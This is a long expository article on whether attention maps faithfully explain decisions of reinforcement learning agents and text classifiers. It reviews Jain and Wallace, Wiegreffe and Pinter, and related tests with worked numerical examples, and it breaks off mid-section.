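# Do attention weights explain why reinforcement learning agents act?

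## What attention weights are and what it takes for them to explain an action

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. Many game-playing programs and robot controllers trained this way contain an attention layer, a part of a neural network that gives each piece of the input a weight between 0 and 1 and passes on the weighted sum. Each weight belongs to a place in the input, so researchers can draw the weights over a game screen or camera image as a heatmap, called an attention map. If the map is bright over an approaching enemy when the program fires, viewers may infer that the program fired because of the enemy.

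Researchers dispute whether that conclusion follows. The dispute began with programs that classify text. Jain and Wallace (2019) found in *Attention is not Explanation* that very different attention weights often gave the same prediction in these programs. Programs that act raise a further difficulty, because people usually want to know why such a program did one thing rather than another.

### Agents, policies and value estimates

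An agent is a system that acts in an environment. At each time step it receives an observation, such as a frame of a video game, and selects an action. The environment then changes and gives the agent a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the function from what it observes to a probability for each action. The usual goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less (Anzalone, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*).

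Most networks compute the policy in two steps. They first output a raw score for each action, then apply a function called the softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The results are positive and add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Adding the same number to every score does not change the probabilities.

Many agents also compute a value estimate, which is a prediction of the return from the current situation. Training uses it to improve the policy. One network often produces both the policy and the value estimate. In the agents studied in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018), the final layer has one unit for each action and one more for the value estimate. This makes any heatmap harder to interpret, because part of the screen can affect the value estimate without affecting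 the choice of action. The score counter may be an example, since it indicates how well the game is going but is rarely useful for choosing whether to move left or right.

### The attention computation

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built attention into an agent that plays Atari games. Their design makes each step of the computation easy to see.

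An image-processing network first turns the frame into a coarse grid. For each grid location *i* it produces two lists of numbers: a key *kᵢ*, which the layer uses for matching, and a value *vᵢ*, which holds the content to pass on. (This "value" has nothing to do with the value estimate.) A second network, which carries the agent's memory from the previous time step, produces a third list, the query *q*. The layer compares the query with each key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products:

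*sᵢ = q · kᵢ*

A high score means a close match. The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

*aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)*

Take three locations with scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the attention weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Finally, the layer multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results:

*o = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ*

The sum *o* goes to the memory network, which produces the policy and the value estimate. A query, its weights and its sum make up one attention head. Mott and colleagues gave their agent four heads, so each frame has four attention maps.

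Three features of this computation limit what a map can mean. First, a location whose value is zero adds nothing to the sum, however large its weight. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a study of an agent that plays Minecraft, therefore distinguishes attention weights from attention outputs, which are the weights multiplied by the values. Second, a grid location does not correspond exactly to a patch of the screen, because the image-processing network mixes neighbouring pixels before the attention layer operates and, in the design of Mott and colleagues, also mixes in information from earlier frames. Third, the weights describe only one stage of the computation. Later layers can amplify the sum or discard most of it, and in some designs information also reaches the output by routes that bypass the attention layer.

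### Built-in attention and post-hoc saliency maps

The attention described so far is built-in attention, which the network uses to compute the action. A post-hoc saliency map looks similar, but researchers calculate it after training the network, either from gradients (how fast the output changes as each pixel changes) or by altering the input and recording how the output changes.

Greydanus and colleagues introduced a widely used method of the second type. They blur one small spot of the current frame, run the network again, and measure how far the action scores have moved. If *I* is the original frame, *A* a blurred copy of the whole frame, and *M* a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen spot and fades to 0 around it, the altered frame is

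*I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M*

Writing *u(I)* for the list of raw action scores, the saliency of the spot at (*i*, *j*) is

*S(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²*

The formula gives half the sum of the squared changes in the actions' scores. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this calculation at every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarge the result to cover the frame. A parallel formula uses the value estimate instead of the action scores to produce a separate map for the critic, the part of the agent that estimates value.

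The formula squares the changes in the scores, which removes their sign, so a bright spot may have made the chosen action either more or less likely. The formula also uses raw scores, which Greydanus and colleagues preferred to probabilities because the maps came out sharper. As a result, a spot can light up even when blurring it leaves the policy unchanged. Suppose an agent has two actions with scores of 2 and 1, and blurring a spot raises them to 3 and 2. The saliency is ½(1 + 1) = 1, but the probabilities are still 73% and 27%.

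Blur saliency comes from intervening on the input, so it gives some evidence about cause and effect. But as Mott and colleagues point out, methods that alter the input cannot reveal some kinds of behaviour, such as decisions that depend on something absent from the frame. Built-in attention consists of numbers the network used, and Mott and colleagues argue that it therefore gives more assurance that the attended regions cause the actions. They also concede that their maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

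### Faithful and plausible explanations

Whether an attention map is right depends on what it is meant to show. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, and most later work uses this distinction. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it correctly describes what the network's output depended on. An explanation can have either property without the other.

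Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasoning the program never carried out. They conclude that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in testing its faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by inspection how the network reached its output would not need the explanation. This rules out the most common evidence for attention maps, which is that the bright areas fall on the objects a person would have looked at.

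They are equally sceptical of evidence from users. In their invented example, a program highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users do better with these highlights because sensible-looking ones go with correct answers, even though the highlights give no information about how the program works.

Attention still needs to be tested as an explanation when it is built into the network. Jacovi and Goldberg call inherent interpretability "a claim until proven otherwise", and they want the same tests for built-in attention as for post-hoc methods. They also argue for judging how faithful an explanation is, and for which networks and inputs, rather than simply calling it faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so a counterexample can always be found. *Natural Language Autoencoders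 Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts these definitions, including the idea of degrees, and adds that a check on an explanation must be able to show that the explanation is wrong.

### Three questions people bring to a heatmap

Suppose an agent in a shooting game fires, and its attention map is bright over an enemy ship. A researcher may want to know where in the frame the network read information. Built-in attention weights come close to showing this, because a location with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to the sum. It is still unclear what information a highly weighted location held and what later layers did with it.

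The network may have received that information without it changing the action. The agent might well have fired even if the ship had been absent or the attention layer had given it no weight, as an agent that fires at every opportunity would. Attention weights from a single run can't rule this out. To test it, someone has to change the input or the network and run the network again.

People may also want to know why the agent fired rather than moving left. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which reviews social science research on explanation, finds that people's requests for explanations nearly always take the form "Why P rather than Q?" Answering such a question requires evidence that a region affected the two actions differently, not just that it affected the network.

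*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) uses a chess position to show how much the answers to the last two questions can differ. The program Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6, trapping Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in this, but earlier saliency methods, including blur saliency, mark it as important because removing it changes the expected reward of every move by roughly the same amount. They also mark a black pawn on c6, because removing it improves a different bishop move. Although both pieces affect Stockfish's assessment of the position, neither explains why it chose this move.

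Puri and colleagues propose a remedy that combines two measurements for each piece. They convert the expected rewards of all the moves into shares with a softmax, and record how much the chosen move's share falls when the piece is removed (Δ*p*). They then measure how much the other moves' shares change relative to each other, and convert this into a number *K*, which is 1 when nothing changes and approaches 0 as the changes grow. The saliency of the piece is 2*K*Δ*p* / (*K* + Δ*p*), which is high only if both numbers are high. White's queen has a low Δ*p* and the pawn has a low *K*, so neither gets a high saliency.

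Forty chess players were given fifteen puzzles. They solved 57% of them without a map, 72% with the new maps and 41% with blur saliency. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, this test measures the maps' usefulness, not their faithfulness. But the results suggest that a map that mixes up influence and preference can be worse than no map.

A heatmap of any kind also covers only one moment, but an agent often prefers an action because of what it leads to. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) describes a method that samples actions from a policy, simulates what follows, and arranges the results in a tree, so that a person can compare the futures the agent was choosing between. The method needs a simulator of the environment. In the paper's case study, it revealed later behaviour that does not show up when the action at a single time step is attributed to parts of the input.

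### One example and several tests

The common tests of attention are easiest to compare on a small example. Suppose an agent attends to three locations with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the locations have values of 2, 0 and 6. The weighted sum is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.0. The agent fires whenever the sum is above 1.8, so it fires here. The attention map is brightest at location 1, and a person who saw the map would say that the agent fired because of what was there.

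An erasure test removes an attended item, or its weight, and measures the change in output. An attention swap keeps all the items and replaces the learned weights with shuffled, uniform or deliberately different ones.

| Test | Weights after the change | Sum | Does the agent fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Delete location 1 and rescale the rest to sum to 1 | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 2.0 | Yes |
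| Delete location 1 without rescaling | 0, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6 | No |
| Delete location 3 and rescale | 0.78, 0.22, 0 | 1.56 | No |
| Delete location 3 without rescaling | 0.7, 0.2, 0 | 1.4 | No |
| Swap in quite different weights | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Swap in uniform weights | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.67 | Yes |

A researcher who deletes the most attended location and rescales the remaining weights will report that the location made no difference, while one who deletes it without rescaling will report that the shot depended on it. Both calculations are correct. Rescaling raises the weight of location 3 from 0.1 to 0.33 and its contribution from 0.6 to 2.0, which happens to offset the loss from the deletion exactly. Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests of heatmaps usually assume that the parts of the input contribute independently of each other, but rescaling violates this assumption because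 deleting one location changes the weights of the others.

Location 3 receives the least attention but is as necessary as location 1, which receives the most. Deleting location 3 stops the shot with or without rescaling, although its weight is a seventh of location 1's. Location 3 matters because its value is large, which the attention map does not show. Location 2 has twice the weight of location 3 but contributes nothing.

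Different swaps also give conflicting results. Weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 would make a very different heatmap, with location 2 the brightest, but the sum would still be 2.0. Jain and Wallace expect the output to change when someone replaces a faithful set of weights, so the original map fails their test. Three of the five other possible orders of the original weights lead to a shot. Uniform weights change the sum by a third but not the action, so the result also depends on whether the researcher records the network's internal numbers or what the agent does.

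An input intervention changes what the agent observes, for instance by moving an object, and reruns the whole network. The keys change along with the values, so the attention weights change too. This test gives good evidence about what the agent responds to, but it does not isolate the attention layer's part in the response.

So readers learn little from a statement that attention "passed" or "failed" a test unless they know what the researchers removed, whether they rescaled the rest, and which output they measured. In this example, the map correctly shows where most of the weight went, but it is an incomplete explanation of why the agent fired because it leaves out a location that was necessary for the shot.

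### The claim in 2026

Researchers still read attention maps as explanations. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a vision-language-action model, a robot policy built from a pretrained vision-language model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Liu and colleagues plot the attention weights between patches of the image and the model's action tokens, the internal units from which it computes movements. The bright areas fall on the robot's gripper and the objects it handles, and they describe this result as "providing high interpretability". They also take the dark background as evidence that visual distractions do not affect the policy.

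The support for this reading is how the heatmaps look, which is evidence of plausibility. In the versions drawn over the raw camera images, only the top 3% to 10% of the attention mass is coloured, so most of the weight is invisible. Liu and colleagues ran one experiment similar to an attention swap. They replaced attention-based weights with uniform ones, and success on a set of simulated tasks fell by about a point. But those weights came from a separate prediction network that helps train the policy and is not used once the robot is running, so the experiment does not test the maps from action to image.

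Anzalone makes the claim more carefully. Some of the agents in his survey search for new theories in particle physics by assembling a graph of particles and the couplings between them. He writes that when such an agent's policy uses attention over the graph, the weights indicate how strongly each relation contributes to the policy's decision at each step. Taken literally, this means the weights show both where the network read information and how much that information mattered. But he then warns that attention weights are "not reliable explanations on their own", citing Jain and Wallace's findings. He adds that nobody has yet reported this kind of analysis for the theory-building agents.

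*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) is similarly cautious. It treats pictures of attention as a source of hypotheses that researchers must then check by intervening in the network. This modest role is much easier to defend than the one Liu and colleagues give to their heatmaps.

### How the agents learned

The evidence about attention in agents comes from game-playing programs and robots, and the two groups mostly learned in different ways. The Atari and racing agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which they tried actions, received rewards, and adjusted their policies to collect more reward.

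The Minecraft agent learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) collected about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos. The videos did not record the players' keypresses and mouse movements, so the researchers trained a separate network on about 2,000 hours of labelled play to infer them. They then trained the agent to assign high probability to whatever the human player did next (behavioural cloning). The version that Jucys and colleagues studied also had more than 230,000 in-game hours of reinforcement learning aimed at making a diamond pickaxe.

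Robot policies learn mainly by imitating demonstrations. Liu and colleagues observe that well-known systems such as OpenVLA and π0 rely almost exclusively on successful demonstrations, and *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) uses π0 and a smaller model, SmolVLA, as representatives of imitation learning. One exception is WorldGuide, which adds a learned reward to the imitation objective.

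All these systems compute attention the same way, and the same tests apply to them, but they may differ in what the network learns to attend to and how much its actions depend on it. An imitating policy is trained to match the demonstrator, so it can pick up any cue that accompanies the demonstrator's movements, whether or not the cue matters for the task. An agent that learns from reward learns the consequences of its own actions. It often also uses the same attention layer to estimate value, which competes with using that layer to choose actions.

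Even among agents trained by reinforcement learning, attention depends on the reward function. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compares simulated driving agents trained with different rewards. Agents penalized for getting too close to a collision kept more attention on other road users, even when nothing dangerous was happening. In 16 of 26 scenarios, their attention to other road users during these safe periods was on average 151% higher than that of agents with a minimal reward.

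Results from robots therefore apply only partly to reinforcement learning agents. If a robot policy's attention map looks sensible but its actions depend on something else, that is a reason to distrust untested maps from any agent with a similar attention layer, but it does not show how often the same thing happens in agents that learned from reward. A favourable result applies even less well, since it shows only that one network, after one kind of training, came to depend on what it attended to.

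## Text classifiers: shuffling and replacing the attention weights

Jain and Wallace trained small networks on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, and asked whether the words with the highest attention weights were responsible for the output. Their networks are much simpler than game-playing agents, with a single attention layer and, in the classification tasks, a single number as output. This makes it easy to change the weights and see how the output changes.

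### Attention compared with other measures of importance

In each network, an encoder turns every word into a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. The attention layer computes the weighted sum Σᵢ *aᵢhᵢ* of the hidden states *hᵢ*, and a final layer computes the prediction from this sum. Jain and Wallace mostly used a BiLSTM as the encoder. This is a recurrent network that reads the text forwards and backwards, so any word can influence the hidden state of any other.

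They trained these networks on three kinds of task:

- **Classification:** the sentiment of film reviews (the SST and IMDB datasets), the topic of news articles and newsgroup posts, mentions of drug side effects in tweets, and two diagnoses from hospital discharge summaries.
- **Question answering:** questions about CNN news articles and about short artificial stories (bAbI).
- **Inference:** whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither (SNLI).

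If attention weights explain predictions, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared attention with two such measures, the gradient of the output with respect to each word and the change in output when the word is left out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. For the BiLSTM, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out scores, depending on the dataset and class.

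Jain and Wallace found that the correlations between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately. They suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the lower correlations. Its hidden state for one word also holds information about other words, so a word may get a high attention weight because of something elsewhere in the text. Agents that process the image before the attention layer have the same problem.

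Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention, except on SNLI. Jain and Wallace do not treat either one as a true measure of importance.

### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Their other experiments are attention swaps. In the simplest, they kept the hidden states of a text fixed, reassigned its attention weights to words at random 100 times, and recorded the median change in the prediction. They measured the change by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities:

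*TVD(y, y′) = ½ Σ_c |y_c − y′_c|*

For many texts, shuffling the weights barely changed the output, even when one word had held most of the weight. For example, in a negative review that calls a film a waste of time, the attention map highlights "waste", and the network gives a probability of 0.01 that the review is positive. Shuffling the weights changed this probability by a median of 0.006.

Jain and Wallace then searched for weights that differ as much as possible from the learned ones but leave the prediction almost the same. They call these adversarial weights. For a text with learned weights *a*, the search looks for new weights *a′* that

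*maximise JSD(a′, a) subject to TVD(y(a′), y(a)) ≤ ε*

Here *y(a)* is the prediction under weights *a*, and ε is 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of weights differ, from 0 when they are identical to about 0.69 when no word has weight in both. The full version searches for several sets at once and adds a term that pushes them apart.

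The search often found weights near the maximum distance from the original ones. For the film review, it found weights that highlight "was" instead of "waste" and give the same output of 0.01. Such alternatives were only slightly harder to find when the original weights put a high value on a single word.

The clearest exception was the Diabetes task, in which the network predicts whether a discharge summary carries the code for diabetes. When the network predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights greatly changed the output, and the search found only weights similar to the original ones. According to Jain and Wallace, this is because a few words indicate diabetes very reliably, and the prediction drops if the network does not attend to them. When the network predicted no diabetes, the search again easily found very different weights.

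### The exclusivity argument and the reply

Jain and Wallace's argument from these experiments has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a set of attention weights explains a prediction, very different weights should give a different prediction.
2. For most texts, very different weights give almost the same prediction.
3. So the attention weights do not explain the predictions.

The first premise is that an explanation must be exclusive. Jain and Wallace hold that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the model's output on the film review, so neither map can be taken to show the reason for it.

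Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reject this premise. They argue that attention offers *an* explanation of the output, and that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. For example, a review may contain several damning words, any of which would be enough to classify it as negative. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this objection and answered that the network should then highlight all of those words.

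More recent work suggests that requiring an explanation to be unique is too strict. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined a tiny network trained to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different parts of the network computed the answer perfectly on their own, and each part had several valid interpretations. A uniqueness requirement would therefore rule out this kind of detailed analysis as well as attention maps.

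Wiegreffe and Pinter also dispute the second premise. The attention weights come from a component trained together with the rest of the network, and Jain and Wallace broke that connection. Jain and Wallace also searched separately for each text, so they never showed that any trained network would produce the alternative maps. Their search could also vary the weights in many ways. An IMDB review has 179 tokens on average, so the weights, which must sum to 1, can vary in 178 independent ways. Holding a single output fixed removes only one of these, so it is unsurprising that the search succeeds, just as it was easy to find different weights with the same sum in the three-location example.

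This objection weakens the adversarial search more than the shuffling test, which orders the weights at random instead of searching for weights that keep the prediction the same. If most random orders give the same prediction, the prediction did not depend on which word had which weight. This conclusion does not require explanations to be exclusive. It also holds even though the network would never have produced the shuffled weights by itself, because moving a part of a machine into a position it never normally takes can still show whether the machine depends on that part.

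### Four tests of a trained attention layer

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the correlation results but propose four tests to replace the swaps. They ran the tests on the classification tasks with the same BiLSTM design.

**Uniform weights.** "Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether the tasks need attention by training networks whose attention weights were always equal. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. Uniform weights lowered the score from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, from 0.942 to 0.934 on the newsgroup posts and from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST. The losses were larger on IMDB (0.902 to 0.879), Anemia (0.938 to 0.899) and Diabetes (0.775 to 0.706). The paper dropped AG News and the newsgroup posts from its later tests on the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

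**Random seeds.** They trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting point, to measure how much attention maps vary for that reason alone. On SST the maps were surprisingly stable. On Diabetes, the maps for patients without the disease varied widely, which makes Jain and Wallace's very different adversarial maps for these patients less impressive.

They trained a network that processes each word without its context, and gave it attention weights that it had not learned itself. If the weights pick out important words, they should help this network too.

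| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Learned by the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Learned by an adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped more than the ones the simple network learned for itself, so they are not arbitrary.

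**An adversary trained on the whole dataset.** The last row of the table comes from networks that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to imitate the original predictions with different attention. For each text, the training minimises

*TVD(y_adv, y_orig) − λ KL(a_adv ‖ a_orig)*

where KL is another measure of the distance between two sets of weights, and λ sets how much that distance counts. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this method has to find one set of network parameters that works for every text.

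On all four tasks, adversaries matched the original F1 scores while their attention weights differed from the originals by an average JSD of more than 0.4. Beyond some point, though, moving the weights further from the originals usually made the adversaries less accurate at imitating the original predictions, so the weights were harder to manipulate than Jain and Wallace's results suggest. SST was again an exception, with almost no loss of accuracy.

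Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something real about how words relate to the output, since the adversarial weights were mostly poor guides for the simpler network. They are right, but this result doesn't establish faithfulness. It shows that the trained weights mark words that are useful for the task, not that the BiLSTM's own prediction depended on those words. An adversary's weights may also describe its own hidden states correctly and still be useless to a network that sees each word in isolation. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that the adversaries should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account from attention.

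### Why the result depends on the task

Both papers' firmest conclusions came from text classification. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, compared text classification with translation and with tasks that involve two texts. They trained some networks with uniform attention weights from the start, and trained others normally before replacing or shuffling the attention weights. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for translation, where it gives the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations.

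| Task | Learned weights | Uniform from the start | Uniform after training | Shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| News topics (AG News) | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Questions on news (CNN) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

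Vashishth and colleagues attribute the gap to what the attention weights depend on. In single-text classification, a word's attention score depends only on its own hidden state, so the layer acts as a gate that scales each word's contribution up or down. In tasks with two texts, the score also depends on the other text, and in translation it depends on the words produced so far. They conclude that attention weights explain the model's output in two-text tasks and translation, but not in single-text classification.

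In the basic SNLI network, the classifier receives a weighted sum of the first sentence's hidden states, and the second sentence affects that sum only through the weights. Uniform weights therefore remove all information about the second sentence, and accuracy falls to about 34%, which is what guessing among three answers would give. This shows that the network needs its attention weights, but not that the words with the highest weights are the reason for a particular answer.

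In the IMDB row, a network trained with uniform attention weights loses less than a point, while one given uniform weights only after training loses 6.3 points. The task can be done without learned attention, but a network that learned to use attention still partly relies on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform test measures only whether the task needs learned attention. To find out why a particular trained network gave its output, researchers have to change that network's attention weights.

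Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the highest attention weights were relevant to the prediction. For IMDB reviews with the original weights, the words made sense and the prediction was correct in 79.5% of cases. After shuffling, the words usually made no sense, but 84% of the predictions were correct, compared with 91% before. People therefore found the original IMDB weights plausible, even though the network could do nearly as well with shuffled ones. On bAbI questions, shuffling cut the share of correct predictions from 98% to 24%.

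A later study supports the division between tasks. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, reproduced Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries for classification, but could not make the method produce different weights for question answering or inference. They mention this only briefly, without figures. Failing to find different weights is also weaker evidence than finding them, especially since Jain and Wallace had found alternatives in all their datasets by searching text by text.

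Their main experiment measured how much information the hidden states at each attention rank carry about the output. For a BiLSTM with additive attention, which computes scores with a small network, the most attended states were nearly always the most informative (an average rank correlation of 0.92). The correlation was much weaker for dot-product attention, the kind used in the Atari agent of Mott and colleagues, averaging 0.45 across encoders.

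The adversarial classifiers had different attention maps from the normal ones but scored almost as well on this measure, so the measure cannot show which map to believe. It also applies to hidden states rather than words, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

### Training networks to depend on their attention

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain why classifiers can be so indifferent to their attention weights. The final layer multiplies the weighted sum by a matrix *W* and adds a constant *b*. Because the weights sum to 1, the resulting score can be rewritten:

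*W(Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ) + b = Σᵢ aᵢ(Whᵢ + b)*

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the scores that each hidden state would give if it had all the attention. If three words give scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, the average stays between 1.9 and 2.1 whatever the weights are.

Tutek and Šnajder found this pattern in trained networks. In an example from SST, most words taken alone, including words with no sentiment, gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. The encoder had already spread information about the answer across the text before the attention layer, so it hardly mattered which words got the most weight.

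The formula also fits the Diabetes exception. If only a few words give a high score for diabetes, the average is high only when those words have most of the weight. In Tutek and Šnajder's experiments, every change to the attention weights of trained Diabetes networks reduced the F1 score to 0. Yet the networks that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained on the same task with uniform weights reached 0.706.

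Their remedy is to keep each hidden state close to its own word. One method, called tying, adds a penalty to the training objective:

*(δ/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²*

Here *T* is the number of words, *eₜ* is the network's initial representation of word *t*, and δ sets the strength of the penalty. Another method hides 15% of the words and trains the network both to fill them in and to classify the text.

Both made the networks depend more on their attention but slightly lowered their performance. On IMDB, with additive attention, tying lowered the F1 score from 88.3 to 87.1 (out of 100), while the loss from shuffling rose from 13.4 points to 43.3. On SST, the loss from shuffling rose from 5.0 to 18.0. Adversaries also lost more accuracy in obtaining different weights when they imitated a network trained to fill in hidden words. Attaching the word's initial representation to its hidden state did not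 reliably help.

Tutek and Šnajder warn that their methods can fail, and their preliminary results for deeper encoders are discouraging. In networks without the remedy, the loss from shuffling on IMDB fell from 13.4 points with one recurrent layer to 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. If this pattern holds more widely, agents with deep encoders before their attention layer may depend on their attention weights even less than these classifiers do.

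Jain and Wallace's title is too sweeping, but one of their findings still holds after the replies to their paper. If a network gives the same output whatever its attention weights are, the weights explain little about that output. Even when a network needs its attention layer, as the SNLI network does, its attention map can be an incomplete or misleading explanation of a particular prediction.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

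Researchers still cite both sides. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, repeats Jain and Wallace's requirements and judges raw attention maps unreliable as causal explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply to defend attention over the sentences of a legal case. It supports this defence by removing the sentences that receive the most attention and checking whether the prediction changes.

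Newer experiments in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) change attention inside language models. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they suspected help models retain context. This raised average attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and a small LLaMA model did not improve significantly. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones, and a larger LLaMA model got worse, though in only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is largely descriptive.

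Their evidence is limited. The share of attention rose from about 1.1% to 1.3% or 1.4%, they confirmed the increase only at a distance of five tokens, and their largest model has 3.2 billion parameters. They also argue that how fast attention fades with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts. But in their main comparison, the model whose attention faded faster retrieved fewer facts at long range, as one would expect if attention mattered.

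*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) finds a similar gap between weight and effect in networks that learn how much each layer should take from earlier layers. Removing one source had no detectable effect, even though it had up to a tenth of the weight. Another source had less than half the weight of a competing source but five times its effect.

The task still matters in larger models. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20% of words with the most attention and compared the result with random selections of the same size. When they deleted the other words, attention beat random selection more often on sentence pairs than on short film reviews in all seven language models. This division is similar to the one Vashishth and colleagues found, but it depends on the method. For one Llama model on sentence pairs, attention beat random selection 86.4% of the time when they deleted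 the other words, but only 42.6% when they replaced them with words from other texts.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, take a more constructive approach. They treat the attention weights of each head as a clue whose value has to be measured. In one example, a language model answers a question about field goals in a football game. One head attends to the distances of the goals, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated parts of the text. The method gives every head a coefficient and scores a piece of text *s* by

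*score(s) = Σ_heads θ_head × attention_head(s)*

To find the coefficients θ, they remove random pieces of text from a set of training examples and fit the scores to the resulting changes in the model's output. They can then score new texts without removing anything. The scores were about as reliable as those from methods that repeat the removals for every new text, even when simply averaging the attention of all heads was quite inaccurate.

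## Text models: deleting the attended words, and what deep transformers change

Removing a highlighted word and checking whether the network changes its answer is a more direct test than swapping the attention weights. Serrano and Smith (2019) did this in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently of Jain and Wallace's work the same year.

### Removing the most attended item

Serrano and Smith trained classifiers to sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and to predict ratings from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Their main design has one attention layer that combines words into sentences and a second that combines sentences into a document. They tested only the second layer, where the attention weights apply to sentences.

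The experiment set each text's largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran the final layer. It then did the same with a different item chosen at random. This test is lenient because it checks only whether the weights rank the attention layer's own inputs correctly, not whether those inputs still correspond to particular words.

Removing the item with the most attention nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one, and in most exceptions the two items had nearly equal weights. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the top item's weight was 0.4 higher. The table shows the percentage of texts in which each removal changed the network's decision.

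| Dataset | Only the top item | Only the random item | Either one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

The weights carry some information, since the item with the highest weight mattered more often than a random one in all four datasets. But removing that item left the network's decision unchanged in 86% to 91% of texts. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because the texts are short, averaging between 4 and 16 sentences. They suggest that the evidence is often spread across the text. For example, several sentences in a question about sports may each reveal the topic.

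### Removing items until the decision changes

If several items share the responsibility, a good ranking should still put them near the top. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one after another until the decision changed, and compared four orders:

- random order
- descending attention weight
- descending gradient, meaning how fast the probability of the chosen class rises with each attention weight
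- descending product of gradient and attention weight

Finding the smallest set that changes the decision would mean trying every combination, which is impractical. But if any other order changes the decision with fewer removals, the set removed in attention order is not the smallest.

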